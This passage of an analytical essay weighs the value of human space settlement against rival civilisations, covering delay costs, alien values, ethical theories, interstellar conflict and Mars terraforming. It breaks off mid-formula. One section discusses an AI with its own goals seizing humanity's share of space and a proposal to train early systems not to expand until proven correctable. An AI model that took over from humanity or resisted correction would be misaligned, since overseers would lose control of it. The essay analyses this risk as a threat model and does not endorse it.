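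Riché also suggests that 84% may be too low, because our choices are probably linked to those of many other civilisations, not just exact copies. If anything, I think such a broad link would weaken the conclusion. Exact copies are so rare that they almost never compete for the same galaxies, so if they all stay at home, unrelated civilisations can still fill the space. But 20 civilisations that would share a region equally might all reason alike. If one then decides that the others make its own expansion unnecessary, so do the other 19, and the region stays empty. Riché defines a separate measure of what a group of linked civilisations adds together, but doesn't estimate it for groups broader than exact copies.

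### Survival against quality

Riché concludes that if both hypotheses are right, people who care about the distant future should worry less about whether humanity expands and more about how well things go if it does. Work against nuclear war and engineered pandemics would lose much of its long-term value, although it would still protect people alive today. Work to ensure that an expanding civilisation has good values and can act on them would keep nearly all of its value.

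An example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a settled region is worth 1 if things go well there and 0 otherwise. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving to settle space, and any settled region has a 50% chance of going well, whoever settles it. This is what one extra percentage point of either chance would add, in hundredths of the value of humanity's share if all of it went well:

| Fraction others would recover | One more point of survival | One more point of things going well | Ratio |
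|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 22% | 0.39 | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| 84% | 0.08 | 0.90 | 11 |

Improving quality is worth more than improving the chance of survival even in an empty universe, because in this example half of the futures in which humanity survives are worth nothing. Other civilisations widen the gap slightly if copies don't count, and by a lot if they do. With a 90% chance of things going well and a 50% chance of survival, the first row would favour survival, but the last row would still favour quality.

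The table can't show which chance is easier to change. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it has a lasting effect almost by definition, whereas later generations might undo an improvement in values or make it without our help. MacAskill accepts that we should start out more sceptical about whether such improvements last, but he argues that future people may never make them unprompted, because those in power may not want them. For instance, a society devoted to satisfying preferences may never switch to maximising happiness, even if that would be better.

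That is a fair reply to the claim that improvements would happen anyway, but it doesn't help much with the worry that they will wear off. A factor of 11 could make up for a good deal of doubt about whether they will last, but a factor of 2 probably couldn't, so Riché's conclusion matters in practice only if the copy-counting estimate is right.

### Extinction and uncontrolled AI

The formula compares human settlement with a region left open to others, but some disasters would not leave it open. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, an online post, distinguishes two kinds of disaster. If an engineered disease killed everyone, aliens could eventually settle the space we would have used. If an AI with its own goals took over from humanity, it would probably claim that space and its resources and keep everyone else out.

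One reply in the discussion compares extinction with an AI that holds humanity's whole share of space and does nothing of value with it. On Finnveden's figures, extinction would lose only the 30% of that share that nobody else would have reached, while the AI would waste all of it, so preventing the AI is about three times as good as preventing extinction. This assumes that aliens would use space as well as humans would, and that whoever reaches a place first can keep it.

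The ratio is much smaller if we might be alone, since there is then nobody for the AI to keep out:

| Situation | Loss from extinction | Loss from a worthless AI that takes humanity's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others exist | 1.5% | 5% | 3.3 |
| Humanity is alone | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% chance of being alone | 11.4% | 14.5% | 1.3 |

Using Riché's 84% instead of 70% would raise the ratio in the first row to about 6. The ratio would also rise if the AI's activities involved a great deal of suffering, and MacAskill stresses that such an AI would be far worse than one that merely wasted resources. An AI that had good experiences, or created beings that did, would lower the ratio, possibly below 1.

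Another participant doubts that all AI disasters belong in one group. A single system might kill everyone and then spread through space, but people might instead lose control gradually to many systems, and it is hard to tell whether anything would expand afterwards. Even a spreading AI might meet a stronger civilisation or trade with it. The participant would not give any feature of the world after such a disaster a probability above 90%, which seems right for a technology that doesn't exist yet. For this question, an AI that destroyed humanity and then broke down would belong with the engineered disease.

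Riché uses the distinction to suggest that developers could train early AI systems to prefer not to settle space, and remove that preference later if the systems turned out to be safe and willing to accept correction. If control failed, the AI might still leave space for others to use. In the mixture with a 10% chance of being alone, this would avoid 22% of the loss, or almost 70% with copies counted. The proposal would not stop the AI from killing people, and it would work only if this training held in a system whose other training had failed.

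### What a century of waiting costs

The reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that the term strictly means the loss from settling space later, although people often use it for the loss from never settling it. The two losses differ enormously in size.

If no one else would settle distant space, each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of our reach by Ord's estimate, or one part in five billion of the affectable universe. With slower ships, we could reach a smaller region, and each year of delay would remove the same share of it.

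Delay would also lose us resources to any rival civilisations, because they would get further before meeting us. MacAskill estimates that if we would meet another expanding civilisation in a billion years, each year of delay loses us about a millionth of the accessible resources. At that rate, a thousand-year delay would lose us about 0.1%.

That figure looks several hundred times too high. If both sides travel at the same speed, leaving a year later moves the meeting point, a billion years' travel away, closer to Earth by half a year's travel. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the volume we hold shrinks by three times that fraction, or 1.5 parts in a billion. As a check, if we lost a millionth each year, we would have nothing left after waiting a million years, even though the rivals would still be almost two billion years' travel from Earth.

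| Situation | Galaxies humanity could hold | Share lost per century | Galaxies lost per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, ships at almost light speed | 20 billion | 1 in 50 million | 300 to 400 |
| No rivals, ships at 10% of light speed | 20 million | 1 in 50 million | About 0.4 |
| Rivals met in a billion years, ships at 80% of light speed | 2 million | 1 in 7 million | About 0.3 |

If other civilizations are also expanding, each century of delay therefore loses us a larger share of the galaxies we would otherwise settle, but fewer galaxies in total. Even without the delay, others would have settled the distant galaxies that become unreachable to us each year.

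A rival civilisation that settles a galaxy will use it, whereas nobody from this part of the universe will ever use a galaxy lost to cosmic expansion. The value lost to a rival is therefore $V_h - V_a$, the galaxy's value if humanity settles it minus its value if the rival does. This is zero if both would use it equally well. Racing other civilisations makes sense only for someone who expects humanity to use the space better than those civilisations would.

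### Haste or safety

Bostrom's main conclusion is that safety matters far more than speed, even though a huge number of lives are at stake every second. Extinction would waste everything that galaxies offer, but a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of it because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

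Rivals barely change this. If waiting lost us only the space that cosmic expansion puts out of reach, one percentage point would justify waiting about 55 million years. If we would also meet rivals in a billion years, and their use of space were worthless, it would justify about 7 million years. Even if we would meet them in just 200 million years, it would justify more than a million. The more valuable the rivals' use of space, the longer the acceptable delay. Even on MacAskill's much higher estimate of the yearly loss, a percentage point would justify waiting 10,000 years.

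Few real choices involve delays that long. MacAskill mentions a collapse of civilisation to pre-industrial technology, which might delay settlement by thousands of years, and a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would postpone settlement for perhaps a thousand years to work out what it values. He thinks the loss from such delays is not quite negligible but shouldn't affect what people do. With the corrected figure, a thousand-year reflection would reduce humanity's share by between one and two parts in a million, so it would be worthwhile if it improved the result by even a thousandth of a per cent.

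Waiting for faster ships can also be worthwhile. In an otherwise empty universe, traveling at 81% of light speed instead of 80% would increase the reachable volume by nearly 4%, enough to offset the loss from waiting about 200 million years.

The strongest reason for haste is that life-extending technology, if it came soon enough, might let some people alive today share in the benefits of settling space. Bostrom points out that this could lead someone to want rapid progress even on a person-affecting view, which holds that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and that failing to create extra people is no loss. Someone with this view would have to weigh the risk that people die of old age before they can benefit against the risk that rushing would kill everyone. How soon a rival might reach Andromeda would hardly affect that decision.

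## Whose values would fill space, and what happens when civilisations meet

Reaching a galaxy before a rival is worthwhile only if humanity would use it better than the rival would. Nobody has met another civilisation, so any comparison has to start from what we know about humans and evolution. The comparison also depends on what counts as a good use of a galaxy, and moral theories differ on that.

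### Are humans likely to do better than aliens?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that we should prefer settlement by our descendants to settlement by aliens. They compare what future agents will want for others with what we would want after long, well-informed reflection. The two sets of goals could match, be unrelated or be opposed. Exact opposition is unlikely, because there are far more ways for goals to be unrelated. A match is more likely for our descendants than for aliens, because what we would want on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain.

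This argument matters most to pessimists. Suppose Ana rates human settlement at −10 and Chris rates it at +10. Both think aliens would do 6 points worse and would have a 50% chance of settling the same space if humans died out. Ana expects −8 without humans, so human survival makes things only 2 points worse instead of 10. Chris expects +2 without humans, so survival is worth 8 points instead of 10.

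Agents can do great harm while pursuing unrelated goals. People built factory farms to get cheap meat, not to hurt animals, and future agents might similarly create huge numbers of sentient machines or simulated minds as tools. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a little concern for such minds could prevent much of this harm. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, gives a reason for doubt. Much past moral progress happened because mistreated people campaigned for themselves, but chickens can't do that, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

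In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) also thinks humans are probably kinder than the average civilisation, for two reasons. We seem much more empathetic than most animals on Earth, perhaps because we care for our young and trade with each other. We also tend to agree with the morals we grew up with. The first reason is weak because, as Tomasik acknowledges, other technological species may also have needed parental care and trade. The second would equally lead aliens to favour their own morals over ours.

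Tomasik adds that our descendants would tend to build and simulate minds like their own. Those minds would be more likely than alien ones to suffer in ways we recognise. They would also be more likely to be happy in ways we recognise, which counts in favour of human settlement for someone who also values happiness.

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that any such comparison is robust when based on only one example. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. They have also committed genocide, built factory farms and shown an unusual amount of planned aggression for a primate. Even a complete record of human behaviour wouldn't show whether we are kinder than the average civilisation, just as measuring one person doesn't show whether they are tall.

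Riché therefore starts by assuming that humans and aliens would produce about equal value, and would abandon that assumption only given strong evidence that humans are unusual. This is reasonable for someone whose values don't depend on being human, but someone who cares about distinctively human things, such as music or particular kinds of friendship, already has good reason to expect aliens to produce less of them.

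### Does expansion select for certain values?

Jim Buhler argues in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* that we can do better than guess at aliens' values. Researchers already model how civilisations spread, and Buhler doesn't think predicting their values is any harder. Biologists have also worked out some constraints that evolution would place on any complex animal.

Buhler's main proposal is that expansion favours some values over others. Groups that want to spread will tend to control more space than groups that hesitate, both within and between civilisations. Concern about suffering could be a particular handicap, because groups that have it must spend time and resources making sure their expansion doesn't cause any. If this effect is strong, the humans and the aliens who end up with the most space will both care little about suffering, and it will matter less which of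 them reaches a region first.

The effect may be small, however. Carl Shulman, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, argues that settlers who want to create something valuable would be only slightly slower than those who care only about spreading, because they could claim territory first and decide how to use it later. A civilisation that gave up a trillionth of its speed would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of 10 billion light-years.

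Buhler replies that some precautions can't wait. If the machines that carry out the expansion can suffer, settlers have to deal with that before launch. But a civilisation could also fix its values before it started to spread, which would prevent most of the competition within it. The selection effect is therefore a reason to expect human and alien settlers to differ less, but nobody has measured how much less.

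One commenter on Buhler's post objects that we can leave the question to any future superintelligence descended from humanity, because it will be much better than we are at predicting alien values. This is true of decisions about how to deal with aliens, but it doesn't help people decide now whether to put more effort into preventing extinction or into improving the values our descendants will take into space.

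### What different ethical theories imply

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Settlement is good if it adds lives with more happiness than suffering, whether or not those lives are human. The total view could therefore favour giving way to aliens. Baum imagines a civilisation much more capable of happiness than ours and concludes that humanity might do the most good by leaving space to it, or even by ending its own existence. If each civilisation thought the other better at producing what it valued, both might race to destroy themselves. Baum admits that this may sound absurd but defends it as sacrifice for the greater good.

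It is unclear whether spreading life as it exists today would pass the total view's test. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation like ours spreads through space with its farmed and wild animals. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals relatively more weight.

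On the average view, what matters is wellbeing per individual. Suppose aliens with an average wellbeing of 10 would fill most of space, and human settlers with an average of 6 would make up a tenth of the final population. Settlement would lower the overall average to 9.6, so it would make things worse even though every settler had a good life. If the aliens averaged −2 and the settlers −1, settlement would raise the average to −1.9, so it would count as an improvement even though it added lives with more suffering than happiness. Many philosophers think this counts heavily against the average view.

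Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, and some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of a future with $10^{35}$ happy beings and $10^{25}$ unhappy ones. This future is probably a great success on the total view, since only one being in ten billion is unhappy, but a catastrophe on a strict suffering-focused view.

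DiGiovanni defends suffering-focused views by objecting to the total view, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each give a total of one trillion. Ten billion people in agony at −100, together with three trillion whose lives are barely worth living at +1, give a total of two trillion, so the second world is better on the total view. The strictest suffering-focused views avoid this conclusion, but they imply that an empty galaxy is better than one with trillions of happy people and a single person in extreme agony.

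| View | Nobody else would settle the space | Others would settle most of it and live much as we would | Others would cause far more suffering than we would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Good if the new lives are good on balance | Adds little | Very good |
| Average | Good if settlers live better than the average | Almost no difference | Good |
| Suffering-focused | Bad unless settlers relieve more suffering than they cause | Slightly bad | Good if the others would be bad enough |

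If others would otherwise take a share $s$ of the space humanity could settle, human settlement reduces suffering only if alien settlement would cause more than $1/s$ times as much suffering as human settlement in the same amount of space. In Tomasik's example, aliens would cause twice as much suffering as humans who kept control of their own expansion. If there is also a 50% chance that humans lose control, with results as bad as alien settlement, aliens are only a third worse on average. The table applies both versions of the example to estimates of $s$ from the previous section. The lowest estimate, 22%, is an average weighted by the amount of space humanity would settle. It is far below 70% because humanity would settle 20 times as much space if it were alone, and nobody else would ever take any of that space.

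| Share others would otherwise take | How much worse they must be | Does settlement reduce suffering if humans keep control? | With a 50% chance of losing control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (weighted by space, with a 10% chance that we are alone) | 4.5 times | No | No |
| 70% (others exist) | 1.4 times | Yes | No |
| 84% (counting copies) | 1.2 times | Yes | Yes |

Tomasik estimates a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, without counting happiness. Tomasik still advises people who share this concern not to fight settlement, because its supporters will probably end up with most of the power. It would be better to offer them cooperation in return for safeguards against suffering.

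### Would a moral truth bring civilisations together?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If there is a moral truth, humans and aliens might both discover it, and it would then matter less who settled space. For that to happen, according to Forethought, most of those in power would have to both reach the right view and care enough to act on it.

Tomasik doubts that there is a moral truth and sees no reason why a very intelligent being would have to follow one. Many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and still eat meat. So even if there is a moral truth, that alone gives us little reason to trust aliens, or our own descendants, to do the right thing.

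The agreement among people today may not last either. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people with very different values can work towards them together. Forethought expects them to disagree more once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it wants. A future designed for the most intense pleasure might look terrible to someone who cares about satisfying people's preferences. Forethought compares this to people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

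Anti-realists think there is no moral truth to discover, so we can judge alien settlement only by values that somebody holds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument fits this view well, since it starts from what we would want on reflection. But anti-realists don't have to favour humans. A commenter on the online post *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming...* suggests that if we value something only because humans value it, being impartial means giving weight to what aliens value too. A realist could also favour human settlement, if humans seemed more likely to find the truth and act on it. Accepting realism or anti-realism therefore doesn't settle which civilisation we should prefer.

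### Conflict and trade between civilisations

Civilisations with different values might coexist peacefully. In the Center on Long-Term Risk study described earlier, Tristan Cook uses two deliberately simple models to explore how conflict and trade would change what is at stake.

In the conflict model, all the expanding civilisations within reach fight for everything. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to the space it already holds. The winner gets all the space it could have reached if it had been alone, and the others lose everything.

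Suppose ten civilisations each hold 10% of a region, and each could have reached 40% of it alone. Each keeps its 10% if they stay at peace, but if they fight, each has a one-in-ten chance of getting 40%, or 4% on average. A civilisation with no neighbours still gets 40%. The possibility of war therefore lowers the stakes only in a crowded universe.

People who hold the total view and count the choices of their copies would normally act as if other civilisations were almost certain to exist. In Cook's model, a very high chance of war would instead lead them to act as if humanity were alone. The model leaves out the suffering a war would cause, which might be the most important effect from a suffering-focused view.

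Trade has the opposite effect. A civilisation can spend some of its resources on what another wants, and the other does the same in return. In one version of Cook's model, we could make trades worth more to us than what we give up in 37% of the space that others hold, and trades worth at least twice what we give up in 14%. In a more optimistic version, these figures are 90% and 82%. A civilisation that can trade influences what others do with their space as well as its own, so more is at stake when it has neighbours. If good trades are common enough, even people who hold the average view should act as if others exist, although without trade they should act as if humanity is probably alone.

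Tomasik suggests that humans could trade with aliens by asking them to design machines that suffer less. If this required little of the aliens, a small favour in return might be enough. Forethought thinks compromise of this kind, within humanity, is also the most likely way to reach a very good future if people never agree on values. MacAskill once thought the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value if humanity survived, but he has raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of arguments like these.

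Rational parties can miss good deals if they can't check each other's claims or trust each other's promises. Civilisations a million light-years apart would wait two million years for each reply. They would probably need to show in advance that their commitments would last, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

The risks of contact are also a reason to be careful about announcing ourselves. Baum recommends not sending powerful, long-lasting messages into space until researchers have studied the possible consequences. Waiting would do little harm, and we cannot take back a signal once we have sent it.

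### Could expansion itself cause wars?

Conflict might start among our own descendants long before they met anyone else. The political scientist Daniel Deudney warns that settlements on other worlds could become military rivals of Earth. Technology that can push an asteroid away from a planet could also steer one towards it.

The philosopher Émile Torres argues that settlers around different stars would gradually develop different bodies, cultures and values. No government could keep the peace between them, because its orders would take years or centuries to arrive. Each settlement might then fear attack and have a reason to strike first. Thomas Hobbes thought people would face the same situation without a state. Torres concludes that we should delay settling space.

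Simple physics partly supports this fear. If two settlements are 100 light-years apart and one launches weapons at the other at 80% of light speed, the weapons take 125 years to arrive. Light from the launch arrives after 100 years, so the target has at most 25 years' warning. At 99% of light speed, the warning is at most about one year.

But distance makes attacking risky too. The attacker's information about its target is 100 years old at launch and 225 years old when the weapons arrive. By then, the target could have founded other settlements that would survive and retaliate. Torres's argument is much weaker if weapons can't reliably destroy everything a rival has.

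*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that strategists should take the risk of suffering seriously but argues that this Hobbesian picture is unconvincing. It objects that Torres mixes up different speculative futures and says too little about what might happen if machines replaced biological people. It also argues that treating differences between settlements as a danger comes close to opposing diversity itself, which could encourage totalitarian rule. According to the reply, the greater risk is that people take such fears too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

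The warning about totalitarianism is fair, but it doesn't show that distant settlements would be peaceful. Staying at home wouldn't keep the peace either if other civilisations were already expanding. The best response to Torres may be to agree on rules and ways to enforce them before the first ships leave, while everyone can still talk without long delays. Waiting even a thousand years would lose only a tiny share of the space we could reach (see the previous section).

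### Rescue missions

There may already be suffering in space that nobody else will relieve, which gives even people who expect settlement to cause suffering a strong reason to support it. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for expeditions to help wild animals on other planets. Such missions might take only a small share of an advanced civilisation's resources.

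Tomasik supports the idea but doubts it would be enough to make settlement reduce suffering overall. We don't know that such animals exist or that they can feel, and many people would want to leave alien ecosystems alone. Settlers might also create far more minds than they rescued. According to Baum, Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose settlers used all the light of a similar star, and a given amount of energy supported as much suffering in their computers as in animals. If they spent more than one two-billionth of their energy on suffering minds, they would cause more suffering than they could relieve on a planet like Earth.

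Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful. They roughly estimate that future agents will devote 40 times as much to helping others in ways we would approve of as to the opposite, and will relieve more suffering than they cause. DiGiovanni keeps the rest of the estimate but thinks the ratio should be at most 10, which reverses the result. Both ratios are guesses about people who don't exist yet, so the hope of rescuing others is too uncertain to justify settlement by itself.

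Brauner and Grosse-Holz think there is little value in leaving the decision to our descendants, even though they will know more and can always choose to stay at home. Descendants wise enough to give up a harmful expansion would probably have expanded fairly humanely anyway. Most of the harm would come from cruel or indifferent descendants, who wouldn't choose to stop.

### What settlers would owe to sentient natives

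Most worlds with sentient life may have no technology. Their inhabitants couldn't negotiate, trade or defend themselves, so their treatment would depend entirely on what settlers from elsewhere thought they owed them.

Baum argues that a pleasure or pain matters equally whatever species feels it, once we allow for its strength and how long it lasts. On this view, an alien animal's pain counts as much as an equal pain in a settler. But if only the total matters, settlers could still destroy the animals' home whenever they gained more than the animals lost, and a large enough colony would nearly always gain more. A theory that gives animals rights would forbid this even if it increased total happiness. (Whether microbes have any such claim is a question for the next section.)

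In practice, settlers would rarely have to choose. If they left a planet like Earth alone and let its share of sunlight through, they would lose only one two-billionth of the star's energy. Because they would give up so little, even a small chance that the animals could feel would be a good reason to leave their planet alone.

It is harder to say whether settlers should also help. Charles Cockell, whose view Baum discusses, thinks settlement should go ahead if it would benefit native life, for example by supplying nutrients it lacks. But extra food could produce more animals, and if most of them died young and in pain, suffering might increase. Settlers also couldn't ask the animals what they wanted. They would therefore have reason to study an ecosystem for a long time and start with small changes they could undo.

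None of these duties would protect natives whom settlers failed to notice. Worlds without technology emit no radio signals or waste heat from machines. A telescope might detect oxygen in the air, but Earth had oxygen for more than a billion years before it had animals. No known gas would show that a planet has animals rather than only microbes and plants, let alone that the animals can feel.

A nearby probe could look for movement, nervous systems and signs that animals protect their injuries. Even that evidence might not show whether the animals are sentient, since biologists still disagree about bees and crabs, which they can test in a laboratory. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, about one living world in 2,000 ever has sentient animals, so settlers who found none on the first hundred could easily become careless. A probe that automatically turned every planet it reached into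 raw material could destroy sentient animals before anyone knew they were there. Settlers could avoid this by programming probes to examine each planet before using it, and by leaving any planet with life alone until they had studied it closely.

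## Altering or seeding nearby worlds

Spacecraft that land on Mars carry bacteria from Earth, so people already have to decide what they owe to any life still there. Such life is probably microbial, and microbes almost certainly feel nothing. Decisions about how to treat animals around another star are a long way off.

### What the rules require

Every spacefaring country has ratified the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article IX requires them to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds and damage to Earth's environment from material they bring back. Article VI requires each government to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space.

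The treaty doesn't define harmful contamination. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, turns the phrase into practical limits in its policy on planetary protection, the rules meant to stop spacecraft carrying life between worlds. The policy is voluntary, but all major space organisations follow it in practice. These are the main limits in the current version, COSPAR (2026):

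| Mission | Limit |
|---|---|
| Mars orbiter | At most a 1% chance of hitting Mars in the first 20 years and 5% in the next 30, unless it is as clean as a lander |
| Mars lander | At most 500,000 bacterial spores in total |
| Mars lander that looks for living organisms or enters a place where Earth microbes might grow | At most 30 spores on its surfaces, or on the parts that touch the samples or the place |
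| Mission to Europa, Enceladus or a similar icy world | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a living microbe to anywhere warmer than −28 °C within 1,000 years |

No known organism from Earth can multiply below −28 °C. Mars averages about −70 °C, so the cold provides much of its protection against contamination by Earth microbes. An ocean under the ice of Europa or Enceladus would be warm enough for a single stray microbe to multiply. One study found that material from a spacecraft that crashed on Jupiter's moon Ganymede would take at least 7,000 years to sink to a warm enough layer, so missions there can qualify for looser rules.

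The stated aims of these rules are to keep contamination from compromising research into how life began and evolved, and to keep Earth safe. They don't protect alien life for its own sake. The protected period for Mars lasts only 50 years from each launch, and there would be no reason for it to end if the purpose were to protect Martian microbes themselves.

Crewed missions will make the rules harder to follow. COSPAR says its goals stay the same when people go to Mars, but accepts that crews can't do everything inside closed systems and that nobody can list in advance all the microbes they will bring. A NASA review board concluded in 2019 that people would bring orders of magnitude more microbes than robots have. COSPAR therefore asks for monitoring, quarantine and a robotic check of each new site before the crew enters it, but sets no limit on spores.

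*What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable* (Koeppel, Roelofs and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy covers biological contamination but doesn't explicitly address deliberate changes to a whole planet's climate. The treaty might still apply to such changes, because it also restricts activities that could harmfully interfere with other countries' exploration. Scientists at COSPAR's assembly in August 2026 began discussing what "harmful contamination" of Mars should mean.

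### Do microbes and landscapes matter in themselves?

If only sentient beings have moral standing, nobody can wrong a microbe. The ethicist Kelly Smith finds it hard to defend leaving a planet to microbes, because doing so seems to put them on the same level as people. The main objection to Smith's side is that it would make destroying the only other living world in the universe harmless in itself, as long as no sentient being lost anything. Many people find that hard to accept, though they may be reacting partly to the loss of knowledge, which sentient beings care about.

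Others think all life has intrinsic value, meaning value beyond its usefulness to anyone. Peters (2018), in *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, argues that it does because only living things can experience and appreciate what is good. But as far as anyone knows, microbes experience nothing, so this seems a better argument for valuing sentient life than for valuing all life. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that microbes in particular have intrinsic value.

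The usual objection to such views is that people kill huge numbers of bacteria whenever they wash their hands. Defenders can reply that the value belongs to species or ecosystems rather than single cells. Yet people deliberately wiped out smallpox, as Nesvold notes in *The Thorny Ethics of Planetary Engineering*, and would probably do the same to the bacterium that causes cholera. (Smallpox is a virus, so it may not count as alive.) These cases show that serious human interests can outweigh the value of a microbial species, but not that the species has no value. Martian microbes threaten nobody, so any reason for destroying them would be much weaker than the reason for eradicating a disease.

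The philosopher Holmes Rolston holds that lifeless places can have intrinsic value, so a Martian canyon that formed over billions of years may deserve protection for what it is. But nothing can go well or badly for a canyon, and wind and meteorites alter the landscape anyway. If every untouched place had great value, even drilling a well would be wrong. A more modest version of the view would protect only the most remarkable places, as national parks do on Earth.

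The philosopher James Schwartz is among those who object to terraforming because of what scientists could still learn from an unaltered planet. Their argument gives people with very different values a shared reason for caution. However, that reason weakens as scientists finish their work, and it could even allow someone to destroy any Martian life after collecting enough samples.

Carl Sagan wanted people to leave an inhabited Mars alone: "Mars then belongs to the Martians, even if the Martians are only microbes." The planetary scientist Christopher McKay goes further and thinks we should change Mars to help its own life flourish. Mars once had rivers and lakes, so a warmer planet might suit the descendants of whatever lived there. But microbes that have spent billions of years adapting to cold, salty ground might die in the conditions their ancestors needed. Biologists would first have to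 learn what the microbes need, and even then a mistake could destroy the only alien life we know of.

The views differ most over what to do with a lifeless Mars:

| What matters | If Mars is lifeless | If Mars has microbes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient beings | Alter it if they would benefit | The same, after learning what we can from the microbes |
| All life | Adding life may be good | Leave Mars to its own life, or help that life |
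| Natural landscapes | Leave most or all of it alone | Leave it alone |
| Scientific knowledge | Study it before altering it | Wait much longer |

Valuing all life doesn't mean opposing changes to Mars. Cockell and McKay, for example, both care about microbes for their own sake, and both helped write the most prominent recent case for terraforming research.

### The case for terraforming research

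Terraforming means changing a planet's environment so that Earth life can live there. *The case for Mars terraforming research* (DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues, 2025) argues that debates about whether to terraform Mars will stay abstract until researchers know what is possible, what it would cost and what could go wrong. Nobody had assessed the question comprehensively since 1991. Since then, launch costs have fallen, and climate models and genetic engineering have improved.

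The plan they want to investigate has three phases:

1. Warm the planet by at least 30 °C, enough to start melting ice. Engineers could use mirrors in orbit, insulating material on the ground or artificial dust that traps heat.
2. Introduce microbes that can live without oxygen and tolerate cold, salt, radiation and very thin air. Some organisms on Earth can cope with each of these conditions separately, but the team would need one that can cope with all of them.
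3. Build up oxygen and more complex plant life. Photosynthesis would take thousands of years to make the outside air breathable, although people could fill 100-metre-high domes with oxygen in a year or two.

*A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scale of the first phase. Mars absorbs about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ watts of sunlight. To give large areas a season above freezing, engineers would have to add or trap at least another $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ watts, about 80% of what the planet absorbs now. As little as 3 million tonnes of artificial dust in the air could do this, less than a ten-thousandth of the mass of fluorocarbon gases that would be needed. The roadmap assumes that engineers would have to keep warming Mars indefinitely, because it would not stay warm on its own.

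Both teams want a search for Martian life first. DeBenedictis and colleagues think the scientific importance of any Martian life could justify strong protection for its habitat. The roadmap cites an estimate that robotic missions costing a few billion dollars each could search most of the remaining places where life might survive.

Some supporters also make a moral argument. In Live Science's *Turning the Red Planet green?*, Edwin Kite, an author of both papers, says that living planets are better than dead ones. If that is right, leaving Mars lifeless forever would also be a loss. But people who value only sentient beings would need to know whether any such beings would benefit.

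### What critics think Mars could lose

Koeppel and colleagues compare Mars to a library that scientists have barely started to read. Layers of ice and dust at its poles record up to 30 million years of climate, and buried ice nearer the equator may extend the record by another 470 million years. No mission has drilled a core from this ice. A few samples wouldn't be enough, because researchers have to compare layers from different places to understand them.

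The critics fear that warming would melt or evaporate the ice within a few years, alter minerals that have been dry for billions of years and break down organic molecules. Nina Lanza, who helped write the case for research, shares some of these worries. She told Live Science that changing the ground's chemistry might erase traces of past life.

DeBenedictis and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism by requiring that any warming method be reversible within years. Because Mars has little air and no ocean, its temperature would respond to a change in warming in less than a year. But the warming could still do permanent damage, because cooling the planet again would not put melted layers back in order or revive extinct microbes.

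This affects the order of the tests. Laboratory work on Earth does no harm to Mars, and heating a small patch under a cover would do little harm if scientists had already searched it. DeBenedictis and colleagues suggest that a later step could test climate models by warming the whole planet moderately and temporarily, though not enough to support life. Even this could move or destroy ice, so it should wait until scientists have sampled the ice properly.

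A plan to warm Mars would make cleanliness more important, including on missions that launch long before the warming starts. Some supporters argue that strict protection makes less sense once people live on Mars, since they will bring microbes anyway. But according to the roadmap, microbes that escape from a base probably would not grow on Mars without shelter. Warming would remove that barrier, possibly also for spores inside old landers. COSPAR's limit of 500,000 spores is based on the assumption that they have only a small chance of finding conditions in which they can grow.

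Both sides want to search for life and study the ice first. They disagree mainly about whether institutions can be trusted to keep to that order. Koeppel and colleagues worry that private funders could push ahead without the review and public accountability that space agencies provide. They want COSPAR to draft rules on altering atmospheres and ice, which governments could enforce when they license launches.

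### How much searching is enough?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that microbes live on Mars now. (This is an illustration, since the evidence from rovers and landers doesn't give us a figure.) A search would find them 80% of the time if they exist, and would never raise a false alarm. The chance of finding life is then 8%, and the chance of finding nothing is 92%. That 92% includes a 2% chance that life is there but the search misses it. After a negative result, the probability of life is therefore

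$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

Let $B$ be the benefit of warming Mars and $L$ the loss if warming destroys Martian life. If the only choices were to warm Mars now or never, warming it would be wrong whenever the probability of life times $L$ was greater than $B$. For warming to be wrong, the loss would have to be more than 10 times the benefit before the search, and more than 46 times after a negative search.

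But waiting for a search doesn't mean giving up. Let $p$ be the probability of life, $s$ the chance that the search detects it if it exists, and $d$ the share of the benefit lost through the delay. With probability $ps$, the search finds life and people call off the project, which avoids the loss $L$ but gives up the benefit $B$. Otherwise, the search only costs $dB$. Searching first is therefore better than going ahead now if

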